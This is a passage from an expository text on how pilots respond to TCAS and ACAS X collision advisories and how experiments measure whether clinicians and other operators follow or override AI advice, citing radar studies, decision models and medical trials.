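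To choose a direction, TCAS projects a climb and a descent. In both projections, the pilot does nothing for five seconds, then accelerates vertically at 0.25g (a quarter of the acceleration of gravity) until the aircraft reaches a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute. TCAS picks the direction that leaves more vertical distance when the aircraft are closest, then the mildest advisory that still leaves enough distance. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew climbs and the other descends.

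The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN body for aviation standards, uses the same figures in its standard pilot model. When the advisory changes during an encounter, the standard pilot responds to the new one after 2.5 seconds, with an acceleration of 0.35g. This is a descriptive operator model, but a crude one, because it assumes that every pilot complies after the same delay and with the same acceleration.

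Suppose two aircraft are flying level towards each other at the same altitude. Only one has TCAS, and its advisory to climb comes 25 seconds before they would meet. The standard pilot waits five seconds, takes about three more to reach a climb rate of 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second), and passes roughly 460 feet above the other aircraft. A pilot who waits ten seconds passes about 335 feet above it, and each further second of delay reduces that separation by 25 feet. Researchers count a near mid-air collision, or near-collision for short, when two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other.

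Much of the benefit of TCAS depends on the pilot. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) cites simulations in which TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and by a factor of about 62 if both have it and both crews respond.

### What pilots do

Researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory used a radar near Boston to compare the standard pilot with real ones. Between June 2005 and January 2006 they observed 1,725 resolution advisories, about nine a day. Kuchar and Drumm report the responses to those that told pilots to climb. Only 13 percent of the responses met the TCAS assumption, which means that the pilot began within five seconds and reached 1,500 feet per minute. In another 63 percent the pilot moved in the right direction, but later or less strongly. In the remaining 24 percent the aircraft moved the opposite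 way. (Lee and Wolpert (2011), in *Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters*, give 64 and 23 percent for a Boston study.)

Other radar studies report much higher compliance, the aviation term for adherence. A later US study found 41 percent for climb advisories and 59 percent for descend advisories, and a European one found 59 percent for both combined. These rates differ from Boston's 13 percent partly because of how compliance was defined. The US study counted pilots as complying if they reached 400 feet per minute in the right direction, even if they took more than five seconds to start or never reached the full advised rate. A late or gentle climb could therefore count as compliance in that study but not in the Boston one, so compliance rates are hard to interpret without their definitions.

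Low compliance is not necessarily dangerous either. In one analysis of US radar data, 51 percent of advisories came when the aircraft were already 500 feet apart in altitude, a standard safe separation between aircraft flying visually and those flying on instruments. Another 12 percent came during approaches to parallel runways. In clear weather, controllers at Boston can let two crews approach side by side and keep apart by eye. TCAS has no information about that arrangement and may issue a climb advisory to one crew, who would have to abandon the landing to follow it. It also has no information about storms, terrain, aircraft without transponders or the controller's instructions.

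US guidance tells crews to comply with a collision warning, but lets them decline if they believe complying would endanger the flight, or if they can see the other aircraft and are sure they will stay clear of it. Under the Bayesian rule from the previous section, clearly seeing the other aircraft pass at a safe distance can be strong enough evidence to justify overriding the warning.

### Überlingen: a wrong operator model inside the software

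An override is much more dangerous when the other crew is relying on compliance. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo aircraft were on a collision course over Überlingen in Germany. A controller told the Russian crew to descend. Before he had finished speaking, TCAS instructed them to climb and the DHL crew to descend. Both crews descended, and all 71 people on the two aircraft died.

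TCAS can reverse its advice during an encounter. A reversal would have told the Russian crew to descend, which they were already doing, and the DHL crew to climb. Kuchar and Drumm explain that only the TCAS unit on the Russian aircraft could trigger a reversal, because it had priority. That unit kept projecting the aircraft's path as if the pilot were following its advice to climb, although its own altitude data showed a descent. The projection showed enough separation until the last few seconds, so the unit never reversed its advice.

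(The DHL unit would probably have done no better with priority. Another rule blocked reversals while the aircraft were within 100 feet of each other vertically, as these two were throughout.)

Eurocontrol, the European air-traffic organisation, estimated that similar situations arose more than fifty times a year in European skies and might cause a collision every four years. It proposed that TCAS check during the encounter whether the pilot was complying, by comparing the aircraft's recent vertical motion with the advisory. If the two conflicted, the software would project the aircraft's path from its current vertical speed instead of from the advised manoeuvre.

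Version 7.1 of TCAS revised the reversal rules. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1 using the FAA Fast-Time Encounter Generator* (2009) describes a second change, meant to prevent "wrong way" responses to the spoken advisory "adjust vertical speed, adjust", which doesn't specify a direction. The replacement is "level off, level off", as shown in a table in AeroSafety World (2011).

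### A pilot who may be late

By then the rules had become hard to fix. Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues (2010), in *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic*, told the FAA that TCAS contained "heuristic rules whose justification has been lost". They proposed that engineers instead build probabilistic models of aircraft, sensors and pilots from operational data and agree on how much weight to give each bad outcome. A computer would then work out the best advice.

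*Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* (Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, 2011) extended this approach to include pilots who respond unreliably. It uses a Markov decision process, which models a situation that changes step by step, partly by chance and partly through a decision maker's actions. The warning software is the decision maker, and the pilot is part of its uncertain environment. The state of that environment includes the relative altitude of the two aircraft, their vertical speeds, the time until they are close horizontally, the advisory on display and the pilot's response to it.

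The software chooses the advisory with the lowest expected cost, which the computer finds from

J_k(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) × min J_{k−1}(s′, a′).

J_k(s, a) is the expected cost of taking action a in state s with k seconds left. C is the immediate cost, T is the probability of moving to state s′, the sum covers every possible s′, and the minimum means the software chooses the best action a′ from then on. The computer starts at k = 0, when the aircraft are either too close or not, and works backwards one second at a time. It stores the results in a table, so the equipment on board only has to look them up.

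A near-collision carries a penalty of 1, a first advisory 0.01, a strengthened advisory 0.009 and a reversal 0.01. If waiting isn't an option, a first advisory is worth giving only if it lowers the probability of a near-collision by more than one percentage point. If that probability is 4 percent and a pilot who complies in time eliminates the risk, more than a quarter of pilots would have to comply in time for the advisory to be worth giving. The operator model therefore affects both whether the software should issue an advisory and which one.

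In the model, a pilot who has not yet responded to a first advisory begins to respond with probability 1/6 each second. The chance that the delay lasts at least n seconds is (5/6)ⁿ, and the average delay is five seconds, the same as for the standard pilot. But a third of these pilots take longer than five seconds, and 16 percent take ten or more.

This spread matters when time is short. If the advisory in the earlier example comes 15 seconds before the aircraft meet instead of 25, the pilot has to start within about 9.5 seconds to gain 100 feet. The standard pilot passes about 210 feet above the other aircraft, but about one in six of the probabilistic pilots starts too late. Designers who assume the standard pilot have no reason to make the software warn earlier, because the late warning always works for that pilot.

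Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer tried two versions of the pilot, which differ in what happens when the advice changes:

- In the *linear* model, the pilot switches to the new advisory with probability 1/4 and otherwise follows nothing. The model has 13 states, and their number grows in proportion to the number of advisories.
- In the *quadratic* model, a pilot who was following the old advisory keeps following it with probability 3/4, even if the software has withdrawn it. The model has to track the displayed advisory and the followed one separately, which takes 49 states.

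The quadratic pilot may go on descending after the advice has changed to "climb", so software designed for this pilot reverses its advice in more situations, to allow time for the switch. An odd side effect of the linear model is that a pilot who is already obeying an advisory stops responding with probability 3/4 if the software strengthens it. In the paper's plotted situation, where both aircraft are level, software designed for the linear pilot never strengthens advice to descend.

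### Estimating whether the pilot is complying

The software can't observe the pilot's decision, but it can measure the aircraft's vertical speed. Every second it updates b, its probability for each response state:

b_t(s′) ∝ p(new vertical speed | old vertical speed, s′) × Σ T(s, a, s′) × b_{t−1}(s).

The sum on the right uses the pilot model to predict how the pilot's response may have changed over the last second. The first factor then raises the probability of states that fit the observed vertical speed and lowers the others. The software uses these probabilities to pick the action with the lowest expected loss. The operator in the previous section should weigh the AI's warning in the same way, but here the software uses the calculation to infer how the operator is responding.

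For example, just after a climb advisory, the pilot model gives a probability of 1/6 that the pilot is complying, or odds of 1 to 5. Suppose the aircraft then begins to climb, which is ten times as likely if the pilot is complying. The odds become 2 to 1, a probability of 67 percent. If the aircraft instead stays level, which is ten times as likely if the pilot is not complying, the probability falls to 2 percent. One second later, before any new measurement, it rises to 18 percent because the pilot may have begun to respond.

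In a simulated encounter from the paper, the software calculated an expected cost of 0.044 for "descend", 0.055 for "climb" and 0.046 for no advisory. It advised a descent and strengthened the advisory two seconds later. The simulated pilot responded three seconds after that, and the aircraft passed 441 feet apart vertically. In the same encounter, TCAS gave its first advisory six seconds later than the new software did, and the result was a near-collision. However, the software's estimate of compliance rose rather slowly, reaching a probability of 95 percent only after the pilot had been complying for ten seconds.

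### Results with the wrong pilot

Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer simulated half a million encounters, based on nine months of US radar data. They tested each version of the software with the pilot it was designed for and with the other two. The table gives near-collisions per 100,000 encounters and, in the last column, the share of encounters in which the software issued an advisory.

| Software designed for | With deterministic pilot | With linear pilot | With quadratic pilot | Encounters with an advisory |
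|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic pilot | 5.78 | 14.0 | 9.31 | 11.5% |
| Linear pilot | 5.86 | 7.19 | 6.45 | 12.9% |
| Quadratic pilot | 7.28 | 7.86 | 6.73 | 13.0% |
| TCAS, for comparison | 11.3 | 26.9 | 20.6 | 47.5% |

The software designed for a deterministic pilot performed very well with that pilot, but its near-collision rate was 142 percent higher with the linear one. The software designed for the linear pilot had about half as many near-collisions with the linear pilot as the first software did, and performed almost as well as the first when the pilot responded on time. The difference between 5.86 and 5.78 is well within the simulation's margin of error. To protect against late responses, the software designed for the linear pilot issued about 12 percent more advisories, still far fewer than TCAS.

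The more elaborate quadratic model was no better than the linear one, even when the simulated pilot behaved as the quadratic model assumes. The paper also states that the software designed for the quadratic pilot strengthens its advice more often, but its own table shows the opposite. Allowing for uncertainty about the delay improved results greatly, but modelling in detail how pilots switch between advisories brought no improvement that the simulation could detect.

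No real pilots took part in the simulations, and the probabilities of 1/6 and 1/4 came from assumed average delays of five and three seconds. The simulated pilots could respond late, but they never responded to a first advisory by flying the wrong way, as happened in 24 percent of the Boston cases. The simulations also left out realistic sensor noise. The results are good evidence that the software can tolerate slow pilots, but the simulations didn't test it with pilots who choose not to follow an advisory.

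### How compliance varies with the situation

The 1/6 rule treats every encounter alike. *Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to Collision Avoidance System Resolution Advisories* (Londner and Moss, 2018) used recorded encounters to find out how much a pilot's response depends on the situation. Londner and Moss took their data from a network of radars around large US airports, which receives each resolution advisory from the aircraft and tracks what the aircraft does next. They selected 80,955 encounters from 2008 to 2016 in which the first advisory was to climb or descend. They counted a pilot as complying if the aircraft reached at least 400 feet per minute in the advised direction within 15 seconds.

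Average compliance was 56 percent. To find out what it depends on, Londner and Moss built a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect each variable to those that directly affect its probability. An algorithm searched for a set of arrows that represented the data well and found five direct influences on compliance, from strongest to weakest: whether the advisory contradicts the aircraft's current vertical motion, whether the aircraft is approaching one of two parallel runways, whether the advisory is to climb or descend, the horizontal distance to the other aircraft, and the current vertical speed. In this network, adding the type of aircraft or the class of airspace doesn't change a prediction based on these five.

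The result is a lookup table with a compliance probability for each combination. These are some of the most common ones:

| Situation | Advisory | Compliance | Share of encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel approach, less than 1 nautical mile apart, descending at 500 to 1,000 feet per minute | Climb | 4.4% | 9.0% |
| The same | Descend | 99.98% | 5.0% |
| No parallel approach, less than 1 nautical mile apart, level or nearly so | Climb | 38.9% | 4.6% |
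| No parallel approach, 2 to 3 nautical miles apart, level or nearly so | Climb | 70.0% | 7.1% |

The 99.98 percent figure is not reassuring, because these aircraft were already descending at 500 feet per minute or more, so a pilot who never heard the advisory would usually count as complying. Adherence has the same problem, as noted at the start, because it counts cases where the operator would have taken the recommended action anyway. The 4.4 percent figure is more informative because complying there meant giving up a landing, often with the other aircraft in sight.

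The network predicts individual responses better than any single rate. Its typical error (root mean square) was 0.39, compared with about 0.50 for the best constant prediction, 56 percent every time. Londner and Moss measured the network's error on the same encounters they used to build it, so it may do somewhat worse on new ones.

### Why an average compliance rate hides risk

Londner and Moss then tested whether these differences affect estimates of safety. They simulated nearly four million encounters, many of them dangerous, and weighted each by how often it would occur in US airspace. They measured the risk ratio, which is the probability of a near-collision with TCAS divided by the probability without it, so a lower ratio is better.

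In one version, every pilot complied with a probability of 66 percent. In another, the probability came from the lookup table and varied between encounters, but still averaged 66 percent. The risk ratio was higher in the second version, by 21 percent when both aircraft had TCAS and by 11 percent when only one did. Using only the average compliance rate would therefore have underestimated the risk, even though the average was exactly right.

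For example, suppose that 900 of 1,000 encounters are mild, with a 1 percent chance of a near-collision if the pilot does nothing, and 100 are dangerous, with a 50 percent chance. Suppose also that complying with the warning always prevents a near-collision. If no pilots complied, we would expect 9 + 50 = 59 near-collisions.

If pilots comply 66 percent of the time in both groups, about 20 near-collisions remain. Now suppose that they comply in two thirds of the mild encounters and 60 percent of the dangerous ones. The average is still 66 percent, but 3 + 20 = 23 near-collisions remain, about 15 percent more. In general,

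average harm prevented = average compliance × average benefit of complying + covariance of compliance and benefit.

The covariance is negative if people comply less where complying matters more. An analyst who uses only the averages leaves out this term and overestimates the protection. If people comply more in the most dangerous cases, the analyst underestimates it.

In the simulations, pilots were least likely to comply in many of the encounters where complying would have helped most, but Londner and Moss give a reason to doubt that real pilots behave this way. The simulated encounters with low predicted compliance were typically head-on, and the pilot had to respond to avoid a possible collision. But the predictions were based on recorded encounters that included aircraft on parallel paths, whose pilots probably had each other in sight and could safely ignore the advice. Pilots on a collision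 course might comply more often. The 21 percent figure is therefore uncertain, although the mathematical point doesn't depend on it.

The simulation simplified behaviour in other ways. Pilots followed either all or none of the advisories in an encounter, and those who complied responded with the standard delay and acceleration.

Such a model can also influence what the software advises. If a climb would leave slightly more room but pilots are more likely to obey "descend", then "descend" may be the safer advice. (A later section discusses choosing advice by expected adherence.)

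### Predicting pilots from their goals

A lookup table can't predict responses to an advisory that no pilot has ever received. Lee and Wolpert therefore start from what pilots want. From interviews, they concluded that pilots have three priorities: avoiding a collision, staying on course and obeying TCAS. They combine these into a score, and the simulated pilot looks for the vertical speed that makes it highest:

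u = α₁ log(δ + d) − α₂ |current speed − chosen speed| − α₃ |advised speed − chosen speed|.

Here d is the smallest distance between the two aircraft during the encounter, δ is a small constant, and the speeds are vertical. Of the weights, α₁ is the largest and α₃ the smallest.

In an example with invented weights of 50, 2 and 1, a pilot in level flight receives advice to climb at 25 feet per second. Climbing loses 2 × 25 = 50 points for leaving the course, and staying level loses 1 × 25 = 25 for disobeying. Climbing scores higher only if it raises the first term by more than 25 points, which requires d to grow by a factor of about 1.65. A pilot who expects to miss the other aircraft by 500 feet in level flight and 700 with a climb will therefore ignore the advice, while one who expects 100 feet in level flight and 500 with a climb will obey. Disobeying can thus be a reasonable response to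 frequent false alarms, and the model predicts when pilots will do it.

The outcome also depends on what the other pilot does, so Lee and Wolpert treat the encounter as a game and model the pilots with "level-K" reasoning. A level-0 pilot follows a fixed pattern of behaviour, a level-1 pilot responds as if the other pilot were level 0, and a level-2 pilot responds as if the other were level 1. Experiments with other games suggest that people typically reason at level 1 or 2. The simulated pilots also consider only a limited random sample of manoeuvres and possible outcomes, so they sometimes choose badly.

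Lee and Wolpert used the model to examine advisories to turn left or right, which TCAS doesn't give. But they set the weights by hand and gave every pilot the same ones. They also left out encounters in which the advice changes, which excludes reversals like the one needed at Überlingen. The approach can explain behaviour and extend to new designs, but its predictions need testing against recorded responses before anyone relies on them.

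Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, also use a game, in which the two pilots are independent players and the other aircraft can make the worst possible moves within set limits. They prove that, from certain starting conditions, the pilot who receives the advice always has some manoeuvre that avoids a near-collision, but they don't predict whether the pilot will fly it.

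### What ACAS X adopted

In the early 2010s, the FAA began supporting the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), a successor to TCAS that has since been standardised internationally. Katz and colleagues describe its core as the kind of table that Kochenderfer and colleagues had proposed. A computer solves a Markov decision process in advance, and the onboard equipment looks up the value of each possible advisory. The process includes a probabilistic model of the pilot, in which the pilot's delay follows a geometric distribution, the same type as in the 1/6 rule.

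ACAS X adopted the simplest of the models above. Katz and colleagues' account of it includes neither compliance probabilities that vary with the situation nor a game between pilots. The state for vertical advisories contains the previous advisory and the aircraft's vertical speed, but no separate entry for whether the pilot is complying.

Besides using the pilot model, the developers spent 15 months adjusting the software and testing it in simulation. They also flew ACAS Xa, the version meant to replace TCAS on large aircraft, in 279 scripted encounters and tested it for nine months in ordinary flights across the United States. Pilots' reactions in the scripted flights revealed problems with the alerts.

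Independent testers have been slower to adopt probabilistic models of pilots, according to *Modeling and simulation of intrinsic uncertainties in validation of collision avoidance systems* (Stroeve, Blom and colleagues, 2020). Stroeve and colleagues argue that testers need their own, more complete models and shouldn't just copy the designers'. If a design rests on a false assumption about pilots, a test that makes the same assumption will not expose the error.

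Simulations by Stroeve and colleagues show that a test can miss near-collisions if it assumes pilots always respond to advisories. They simulated an encounter between two aircraft on a collision course 10,000 times under each set of conditions. When pilots always responded, even if the delay and strength of their responses varied, neither TCAS nor ACAS Xa had any near-collisions. When the probability of responding to each advisory was 80 percent, near-collisions occurred in 0.58 percent of runs with TCAS and 1.14 percent with ACAS Xa. ACAS Xa had the larger average vertical separation even in these runs. The researchers don't offer this single encounter as a general comparison, and they cite large validation studies in which ACAS Xa had fewer near-collisions than TCAS.

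In late 2025, Katz and colleagues wrote that TCAS was still the mandated system. ACAS Xa has published standards and an FAA specification for manufacturers, but TCAS will remain in service long after ACAS Xa arrives, so the two have to coordinate. In January 2025, a regional jet and a US Army helicopter collided over Washington, D.C., ending nine years without a mid-air collision involving a jet airliner anywhere in the world. TCAS worked as intended in that accident, because it is designed to give no resolution advisories below about 1,000 feet above the ground. Better pilot compliance can't help when there is no advisory. Katz and colleagues consider the accident a reason to extend collision avoidance to helicopters with another version, ACAS Xr.

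### What made this modelling possible

Collision avoidance has several features that few other advisory systems share (a later section examines why comparable data are so rare elsewhere):

- The advice comes from a short list. ACAS X has 16 advisories, each of which sets a limit or target for vertical speed, so a computer can compare the advice with the response.
- TCAS and ACAS X broadcast every resolution advisory, and ground radar records how the aircraft moves afterwards. The US network alone had collected over 700,000 encounters by 2018.
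- An encounter lasts less than a minute, and a handful of numbers describe it. A computer can therefore work out the best advice for every combination in advance.
- Designers, regulators and testers share a precise definition of a near-collision.
- Real near-collisions are too rare to study directly, but radar data let researchers simulate millions of realistic encounters.
- Over 25,000 aircraft carried TCAS by 2007, and crews train to follow its advisories, so researchers can pool data from many airlines.
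- The FAA has paid for research on the same problem since the 1970s, and several fatal collisions kept up the pressure to continue.

Even these records don't show whether the pilot could see the other aircraft, which may be the most important fact about an ignored advisory. Without it, analysts can't tell from a radar track whether an override was sound or was dangerous but happened to end well.

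## Testing how operators follow and override AI

Researchers who run an experiment, unlike analysts of radar tracks, know the right answer to every case and decide when the AI will be wrong. They can therefore count how often operators correct the AI's mistakes and how often they reject its good advice.

### A test procedure

A test should compare how well the operator alone, the AI alone, and the operator using the AI perform on similar cases. Researchers need the operator-alone results to tell whether the advice helped, and the AI-alone results to tell whether the operator improved on the advice.

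1. Write down in advance which result will count as success.
2. Collect cases with known answers. Include right warnings, false warnings, hazards that the AI misses and safe cases where it gives no warning, and score each kind separately.
3. Include enough wrong advice to measure how operators respond to it.
4. Ask some operators to record a judgement before they see the advice, and show others the advice first.
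5. Vary how reliable the AI is, how busy the operators are and how experienced they are. Use different orders of reliability for different people, and keep it constant for one group, so that tiredness or practice doesn't pass for a reaction to the AI.
6. Log what operators looked at, how long they took, what they decided and how confident they were. Afterwards, ask whether they noticed anything, and only then ask directly about reliability.

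Measuring how operators respond to wrong advice takes the most testing. If the AI errs on one case in ten, a session of 40 cases gives each operator only four errors to catch. If operators override 58 percent of the errors, researchers need about 94 independent responses to wrong advice to estimate that rate to within ten percentage points. Researchers therefore often add extra errors, but people who meet many errors in an hour may become more suspicious than they would be at work.

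Recording an operator's judgement before showing the AI's advice reveals which answers the advice changed, so researchers don't count agreement as reliance. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee radiologists, counts an answer as automation bias if it matches the AI's wrong suggestion, even if the trainee would have made the same mistake unaided. But asking for a first judgement is a form of cognitive forcing and may change how people use the advice, so researchers also need a group that sees the advice first.

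Asking people why they changed their minds also helps. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents reread mammograms after seeing AI output. When they changed the BI-RADS category (a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks), their reasons were fairly evenly spread, and included the AI pointing out something they had overlooked and trusting the AI more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI.

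### Two definitions of success

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) proposes two criteria for successful oversight. Either the operator and the AI together are more accurate than the AI alone, or they are no less accurate than the operator alone.

The choice of criterion depends on whether the AI could realistically decide alone. If a hospital could legally let the software decide, the first criterion tests whether the clinician's involvement improves accuracy. If law or ethics requires a clinician, the second criterion tests whether introducing the advice does harm. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) makes a similar distinction between "human–AI synergy", where the combination outperforms both the human and the AI alone, and "human augmentation",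 where it outperforms the human alone.

For a choice between two answers, a short formula connects both criteria to what operators do. Let r be the AI's accuracy, f the rate at which operators follow right advice, and o the rate at which they override wrong advice. The final answer is right if the AI is right and the operator follows it, or if the AI is wrong and the operator overrides it. So

accuracy of the pair = r × f + (1 − r) × o.

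The pair beats the AI when this is greater than r, which rearranges to

(1 − r) × o > r × (1 − f).

In words, operators must correct more wrong recommendations than they reject right ones. An AI with r = 0.9 gives nine right recommendations for every wrong one, so operators have nine times as many chances to do harm as to help. If they override 58 percent of wrong advice (o = 0.58), they must follow more than about 93.6 percent of right advice (f > 1 − (0.1 × 0.58)/0.9). Even operators who caught every error would have to follow more than 88.9 percent of right advice.

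The next table keeps o at 0.58 and assumes an operator who is 80 percent accurate alone.

| AI accuracy | Right advice they must follow to beat the AI | Right advice they must follow to match the unaided operator |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | More than 99.4% | 80.2% |
| 90% | More than 93.6% | 82.4% |
| 60% | More than 61.3% | 94.7% |
| 50% | More than 42% | Impossible |

When the AI is very accurate, operators using its advice easily match unaided operators but hardly ever outperform the AI alone. When the AI is poor, outperforming it is easy and proves little, and its advice can make operators perform worse than they would alone. A tester who compares aided operators with only unaided operators, or with only the AI, can therefore make almost any system look successful by choosing how accurate the AI is.

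Adherence alone can't replace f and o. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two thirds of the time and people who follow it two thirds of the time. They could be right in every case if they override only wrong advice, or in just a third of cases if they override only right advice.

The formula doesn't account for operators who override wrong advice but choose another wrong answer, which can happen when there are more than two possible answers. It also treats all errors as equally bad, so f and o need separate values for cases with and without a warning. The evidence that justifies an override differs between these cases too.

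### Where the pair gains and loses

Researchers can count cases in more detail if they record each person's answer before and after the AI's advice. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, classify each case by whether the first answer, the advice and the final answer were right, which gives eight "reliance patterns". They associate automation bias with the pattern in which a person changes a right answer to a wrong one after wrong advice.

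Take 100 invented cases, with an operator who is right on 80 and an AI that is right on 90:

| Operator's first answer | AI's advice | Cases | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 73 | 73 |
| Right | Wrong | 7 | 5 |
| Wrong | Right | 17 | 11 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 3 | 0 |

The operator and AI together are right on 89 cases. This is nine more than the operator alone, because the advice led the operator to correct 11 wrong answers and abandon only two right ones. It is one fewer than the AI alone, because the operator kept a right answer against wrong advice five times and a wrong answer against right advice six times.

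The second row also limits how much the operator can contribute. If the operator and the AI erred on the same cases, that row would be empty, and the operator could correct none of the AI's errors. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, argue that above some threshold of correlation between the two partners' errors, no way of combining their answers by confidence can beat the better partner. The threshold is no use as a pass mark, and counting the shared errors directly is safer. The paper's formula is an approximation for partners who do little better than chance, and for two partners who are each 80 percent accurate it gives a threshold of 3.2, although a correlation can't exceed 1.

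### A heart-sound AI that got worse

Schlicker and colleagues tested both criteria with an AI that deteriorated during the session. Between October 2023 and May 2024, they recruited 48 participants: 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians and 11 more experienced physicians. Each participant listened to 40 recorded heart sounds, saw a visual display of each one, and classified them as normal or abnormal. Half of the recordings in each block were abnormal.

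The participants learned beforehand that the AI had been 96 percent accurate in validation. In fact, the researchers had edited its recommendations by hand so that it became less reliable every ten cases:

| Block | AI accuracy | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1 false warning |
| 2 | 60% | 3 false warnings, 1 missed abnormality |
| 3 | 50% | 3 false warnings, 2 missed abnormalities |
| 4 | 0% | 5 false warnings, 5 missed abnormalities |

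In the fourth block, the sound and the picture also came from different recordings, as an extra sign that something was badly wrong. Half of the participants saw the recommendation before they heard the recording. The others gave their own answer first and could revise it after seeing the AI's.

Accuracy with the AI fell from 81.5 percent in the first block to 58.3 percent in the last. In the first block the participants did worse than the AI, so they failed the first criterion. In the other three blocks they did better than the AI but worse than the group that judged first did unaided, so they failed the second criterion. That group's unaided accuracy didn't change significantly from block to block, which suggests that the bad advice, rather than harder recordings or tiredness, caused the decline.

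In the last block every recommendation was wrong, so participants' accuracy was simply their override rate, the 58 percent used in the earlier example. In the first block, the AI was 90 percent accurate and participants were 81.5 percent accurate, so by the formula they followed at most about 90.5 percent of the right advice. If they overrode wrong advice at the same 58 percent rate, they followed about 84 percent of the right advice, less than the 93.6 percent they needed to match the AI's accuracy.

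After the experiment, only six participants (12.5 percent) volunteered that the AI's reliability had declined. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 37.5 percent said they had noticed the decline. On five-point scales, average trust in the AI fell only from 3.40 to 3.03, even though the AI went from nearly always right to always wrong. Participants also became less confident in their own answers. In the group that answered before seeing the advice, confidence in those initial answers fell although their accuracy didn't. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96 percent led people to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

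The experiment has several limits:

- Every participant met the blocks in the same order, and no group had an AI of constant reliability.
- The mismatch between sound and picture coincided with the fall to 0 percent, so the researchers can't separate their effects.
- A real malfunction would probably be subtler. An AI that is always wrong on a yes-or-no question is actually very informative to anyone who notices, because they can do the opposite.
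- Participants had no patient to examine and little clinical information. They worked in a quiet setting and could replay each recording as often as they liked, so the results say little about workload.
- Many were inexperienced, and 45.8 percent reported no professional experience at all. Controlling for experience didn't change the results, but only 11 participants were beyond residency.

The 58.3 percent therefore shouldn't go into a safety case as the rate at which physicians override wrong advice, but the experiment does refute the assumption that medically trained people will reliably notice when an AI stops working.

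### Does judging first help?

Cognitive forcing is appealing because an operator who has already committed to an answer can compare it with the advice. Schlicker and colleagues expected cognitive forcing to help, partly because Buçinca and colleagues (2021) had reported that such procedures can reduce over-reliance.

Averaged over all four blocks, participants who judged before seeing the AI's answer were about as accurate as those who saw it first. In the last block, those who judged first scored 52.1 percent, barely better than chance, while those who saw the AI's answer first scored 64.6 percent. Many of those who judged first must have switched from a right answer after seeing the AI disagree.

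That gap doesn't establish that judging first makes people perform worse, because each group had only 24 people and their scores varied widely. The reported standard deviations give a 95 percent confidence interval for the difference of about −2 to 27 percentage points. The analysis did find that the groups' scores changed differently across the blocks, but the last block was also the one with mismatched sound and picture. The result is still a good reason not to assume that cognitive forcing works.

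An AI can also make people think by arguing against them. *Beyond Recommender* (2024) compared an AI that recommends an answer with one that only analyses the case and one that acts as devil's advocate. The devil's advocate reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance, whether the AI performed well or badly. The analyst reduced both when the AI performed badly.

With a good AI, this trade is often a bad one. Suppose r is 0.9 and a forcing procedure raises the override rate for wrong advice from 58 to 78 percent. The pair gains two percentage points of accuracy. If the same procedure lowers the rate of following right advice by more than 2.2 points, the pair ends up worse off. A study that reports only less over-reliance has measured half of the effect. (Accuracy isn't the only reason to judge first, since it may also help operators keep their skills, which a later section discusses.)

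### Physicians who could have learned from their patients

Schlicker's participants could recognise wrong advice only by ear. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) showed physicians what happened to each patient, which gave them a different way to recognise when the AI was wrong.

In two online experiments, physicians treated 60 fictitious patients with a rare invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as hardly sensitive. The labels were meaningless, because the drug worked equally well in both groups. For each patient, the physician saw the label, decided whether to give the drug, and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

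In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70 percent of treated patients and 20 percent of untreated patients recovered. The physicians treated 89.3 percent of the patients labelled high in sensitivity but only 55.7 percent of those labelled low. Because the drug raised the chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, withholding it prevented an average of nearly seven recoveries among the 30 patients labelled low and fewer than two among the 30 labelled high.

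Afterwards, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct answer was 50 for both groups. The physicians were too optimistic about highly sensitive patients, giving a rating of 69.5, but almost exactly right about the others, whom the AI had described as poor candidates, giving a rating of 51.

In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70 percent of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians still gave it to 78.3 percent of patients with the high label and 36.8 percent of those with the low label. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2 respectively, when the correct rating was 0.

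Following the label made it harder for physicians to discover that it was wrong. In the second experiment, the average physician left only six or seven "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few for a good comparison with treated ones. An operator can therefore receive feedback on every case and still not have enough evidence to detect the error.

It is unclear how far these results apply to hospitals. Vinas and colleagues recruited people who reported being doctors on an online survey platform. The participants knew nothing about the disease, had no other patient information and were not told how the AI had been tested. As Vinas and colleagues acknowledge, deferring to the only available guidance may have been sensible at the start. This justifies the final ratings less well, because participants had seen 60 outcomes by then.

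The second experiment also can't show how much of the belief in a useless drug came from the AI, because people often credit a treatment when most patients recover anyway and there was no group without labels. Only the difference between the two labels can be attributed to the AI. In the first experiment, physicians who rated the AI as more reliable didn't follow the labels significantly more, so a questionnaire about trust would have been a poor substitute for watching what they did.

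### How much does experience protect people?

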